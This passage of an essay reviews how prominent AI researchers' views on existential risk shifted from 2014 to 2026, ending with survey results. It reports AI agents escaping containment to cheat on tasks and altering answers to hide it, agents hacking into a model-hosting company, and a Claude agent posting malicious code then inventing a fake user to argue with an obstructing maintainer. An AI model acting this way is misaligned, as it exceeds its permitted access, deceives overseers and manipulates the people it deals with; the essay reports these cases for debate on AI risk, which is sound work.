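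By the autumn of 2026, Bengio thought the danger had begun to appear. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), he called recent cybersecurity incidents a preview of what losing control looks like. On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that AI agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating, all against instructions (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). He was even more direct two months later, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

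### LeCun and the same incidents

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, attributed the same incidents to bad engineering. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reports that LeCun had "zero concerns" about such cases. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and he blamed leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which companies test their agents. He said he was not worried "at all" about extinction.

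Bengio said the agents had acted against instructions, and LeCun said they had followed them. These descriptions can both be accurate, because an agent can pursue the task it was given while breaking the rules that came with it. LeCun's description could also summarize what Russell had been warning about since 2014. LeCun found it reassuring because he thought a competent company could build a better sandbox. He had believed the same in 2016, when he wrote that a takeover would require a string of stupid mistakes. The incidents are awkward for that view because some of the best-funded engineers in the world made the mistakes.

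His tone has changed more than his argument. In 2014 he said that people should take the existential risk very seriously, but that there was plenty of time. Around 2017 he told Axios that society had "a lot of checks and balances" to stop evil from gaining unlimited power, and that the rules that restrain profit-seeking companies would also restrain AI (Van Winkle, in *Facebook Head of AI Trusts Society as a Failsafe Against Evil*). By 2023 he was calling the fears "preposterous".

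He gave TIME a fuller argument that year. He said nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand passengers on it untested. Engineers made airliners safe through decades of careful work, and he said they would do the same for AI. He called making AI safe a complicated problem that "we haven't even begun to solve", because nobody yet had a good design for a superintelligent system. He proposed building in objectives that the machine's output could not violate, and he thought choosing them would be rather like writing laws for people. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died while engineers learned to make flying safe. This is the weak point of the analogy if the first AI failure could kill everyone.

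LeCun also said that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and gave orangutans as an example of a clever species without one. Hinton made a very similar point in Toronto, saying that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are different things. LeCun concluded that a clever machine need not want power, and Hinton that it need not want what is good for us. Both conclusions follow, but the orangutan example also shows that harm does not require a wish to dominate, since people have driven orangutans close to extinction by clearing their forests.

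In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun went further than he had in 2023. He said that developing AI with suitable safety standards was safer than building jets, and that because AI improves gradually in many fields, no machine with superhuman powers could suddenly appear and rule humanity. He also said that current AI only reproduced what people already knew, except in mathematics and software development (박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*), which is a large exception because AI is itself software.

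LeCun now chairs AMI Labs, a company he founded to build a different kind of AI from language models. That gives him a commercial reason to think language models are limited, but he was already calling them an "off-ramp" from the road to intelligence in 2023, when he worked for Meta, which was building them.

### Ng and Brooks stayed where they were

Ng's conclusion has hardly changed since 2015, but his reasons have. He used to say that dangerous AI was too distant for anyone to do useful work on it. In December 2023 he told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century was about one in 10 million (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*).

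This number makes extinction by AI within a century about ten times less likely than an impact by an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs. He could justify such a low number by timing alone only if he were almost certain that no machine capable of causing extinction would appear before 2123. But he had written on Quora that nobody in his group could say when the next breakthrough would come. To defend the number, he would need a strong argument that such machines would be safe when they arrived.

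In September 2026 Ng said that the AI industry was stoking fears of catastrophe for publicity and to shape regulation, as it had done earlier in the boom. He had told the senators that large companies wanted rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them, and in 2015 he had already accused AI researchers of bringing up killer robots to avoid talking about jobs. The 2026 wave of warnings began with a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, and Constantin found that people had imitated it rather than coordinated a campaign.

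Rodney Brooks made his views much easier to check on 1 January 2018, when he published a long table of dated predictions about self-driving cars, space travel, and robotics and AI, and promised to review them every year until 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) was the seventh review. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) covers what he nearly got wrong and what surprised him, and adds new predictions about language models and humanoid robots. In July 2026 he retired the old tables, partly because few dates were left and many things had "gone in different directions" from what everyone expected (Brooks, 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*).

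Few others in this debate have scored their own predictions in public for as long as Brooks has. But those predictions do not test what he said about danger. The closest ones concern how much a robot could understand. Brooks gave 2048 as the date for a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog. *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots* (Hiltzik, 2026) quotes him as saying this is "so much harder than most people imagine". He did not expect to live to see a robot that understood people as well as a six-year-old does. Neither prediction is due yet, and nobody alive today will be able to check his guess of "centuries" for malevolent AI.

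Brooks now rates AI's abilities more highly than he did in 2017, when he described deep learning as a single success that had taken thirty years. In *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, Brooks (2026) credits neural networks and reinforcement learning with "tremendous success after success" and compares them to steam power. Engineers first used steam at scale in 1712, to pump water out of mines. It later drove factories, trains and ships, and remained the best answer to new problems until around 1900. Brooks argues that current learning methods may run out in the same way, and that nobody knows when, or how far they can go first.

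He is probably right that something will eventually replace them. But the example of steam is a poor reason for calm, because steam transformed the world several times before it was replaced. Saying "We do not know" is also very different from predicting centuries.

Robert Wiblin, a listener to EconTalk's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), quoted Brooks as saying that "none" of the people worried about future AI had ever worked on AI itself. Brooks was wrong on this point, and Wiblin replied with a list that included Russell, Hassabis, Legg and all six researchers who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

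### Quieter changes

In November 2016 Etzioni changed only his tone. He apologised to Bostrom and told Russell and Dafoe that a recent White House report on AI had eased some of his concern about how the press was treating the subject. He wrote that they still differed on many details, "but time will tell". In MIT Technology Review in February 2020, he listed "canaries", early signs that human-level AI was on its way, such as programs that could formulate their own learning problems. He thought it was too early to worry until such signs appeared. He was now describing evidence that would change his mind, which was a real change from 2014, when he had said that fear of AI rested on a confusion, but his plan works only if the warning comes early enough to act on.

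Horvitz and Dietterich kept to the programme they had set out in 2015. In *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024), Horvitz and three colleagues from the One Hundred Year Study wrote that the next several decades might be a turning point for humanity, comparable to the industrial revolution. In his 2018 note, *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich extended his interest in bugs and shared control to the hospitals, companies and armies that would use AI. Neither work shows that Horvitz or Dietterich had come to expect a machine takeover.

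DeepMind's founders changed their views more. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Hassabis told Axios that the more AI became a race, the harder it would be to keep safe. He wanted international rules but doubted that countries would cooperate, and he was surprised that so few people were discussing life after human-level AI "given the relatively short timelines". Ten years earlier he had described human-level AI as many, many decades away.

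Suleyman moved a long way towards the views of Legg, his old colleague. In 2015 he had compared AI to a washing machine. In November 2025, as head of AI at Microsoft, he announced a team to build what he called humanist superintelligence. He wrote that no developer or safety researcher he had met could give a reassuring answer on how to contain a system designed to keep getting cleverer than people.

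Murray Shanahan, who joined DeepMind in 2017, took the danger seriously without believing that language models want anything. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), he and two colleagues argued that a chatbot plays characters, much as an actor does. They added that a chatbot playing a character with an instinct for survival may do as much harm as a person who really has that instinct, if it can send emails or spend money.

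Paul Christiano mostly changed his wording. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he co-wrote in 2016, illustrated accidents with a cleaning robot and a wet mop. In Toronto in 2026, he told Hinton's audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". His example was a Claude agent that the UK's AI Security Institute had been testing. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. When the project's maintainer obstructed it, the agent invented a second user to argue that the code was reasonable.

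### What changed their minds

Between 2014 and 2017 researchers met more often and found more to work on together, but few of the people in the table changed their estimate of the danger. The conferences in Puerto Rico and at Asilomar brought sceptics and worried researchers together, and the exchange with Russell and Dafoe softened Etzioni's tone. *Concrete Problems* and the work on off switches gave the two sides research they could share.

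AlphaGo changed researchers' views less than one might expect. In 1997 an astrophysicist told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go, and it took 19. Ng repeated his Mars comparison in March 2016, the month of the match against Lee Sedol, and LeCun was still saying "decades" in April 2017. Like chess, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner.

Language models were different because one system could do many things it had not been specifically trained to do. Hinton and Bengio both say this changed their minds. LeCun agreed about the cause, at least in Hinton's case. He told TIME that Hinton had a higher opinion than he did of how clever language models were and how likely they were to lead to human-level AI, and so had realised "all of a sudden" that he needed to worry. Opponents rarely agree on why one of them changed his mind, so LeCun's agreement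 makes the explanation more believable.

In May 2023 Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun, Ng and Brooks did not sign it. Signing this statement was much clearer evidence of what a researcher believed than signing the 2015 open letter.

### How far the famous names mislead

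Five of the eleven people in the table (Russell, Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis and Suleyman) clearly came to see the danger as larger or nearer. None of those who were worried in 2014 or 2015 stopped worrying. LeCun moved the other way, mostly in tone. So did Jürgen Schmidhuber, who is not in the table. He had called Russell's concerns reasonable, but told The Guardian in May 2023 that people should not fear the rise of AI.

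Eleven people are too few to represent a field, and these eleven are famous. The press is more likely to report a Nobel laureate saying that his life's work may kill everyone than a professor whose views have barely changed since 2016. Surveys are a better guide to the rest of the field. Katja Grace and her colleagues asked researchers from major AI conferences similar questions three times, and combined the answers to differently worded questions about dates.

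| Survey | Even chance of human-level AI by | Median chance that it would be "extremely bad" | Want society to give AI safety research more priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 5% | about half |
| Summer 2022 | 2060 | 5% | 69% |
| Autumn 2023 | 2047 | 5% | 70% |

Support for safety research rose before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the expected date of human-level AI hardly moved. In little more than a year, that date then became 13 years earlier, while support for safety research stayed where it was. Ordinary researchers thus changed their minds in much the same order as the famous ones, first about what to work on and then about when human-level AI would come. Even the new date may have been too cautious, since AI experts continued to underestimate progress. According to Todd, a reader would have predicted progress quite well by assuming that whatever company leaders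 promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

The typical estimate of the danger did not change. People were asked to assume that human-level AI exists, so expecting it sooner would change their answer only if they thought that having less time to prepare made a bad outcome more likely. Hinton and Bengio thought so, but the median researcher apparently did not.
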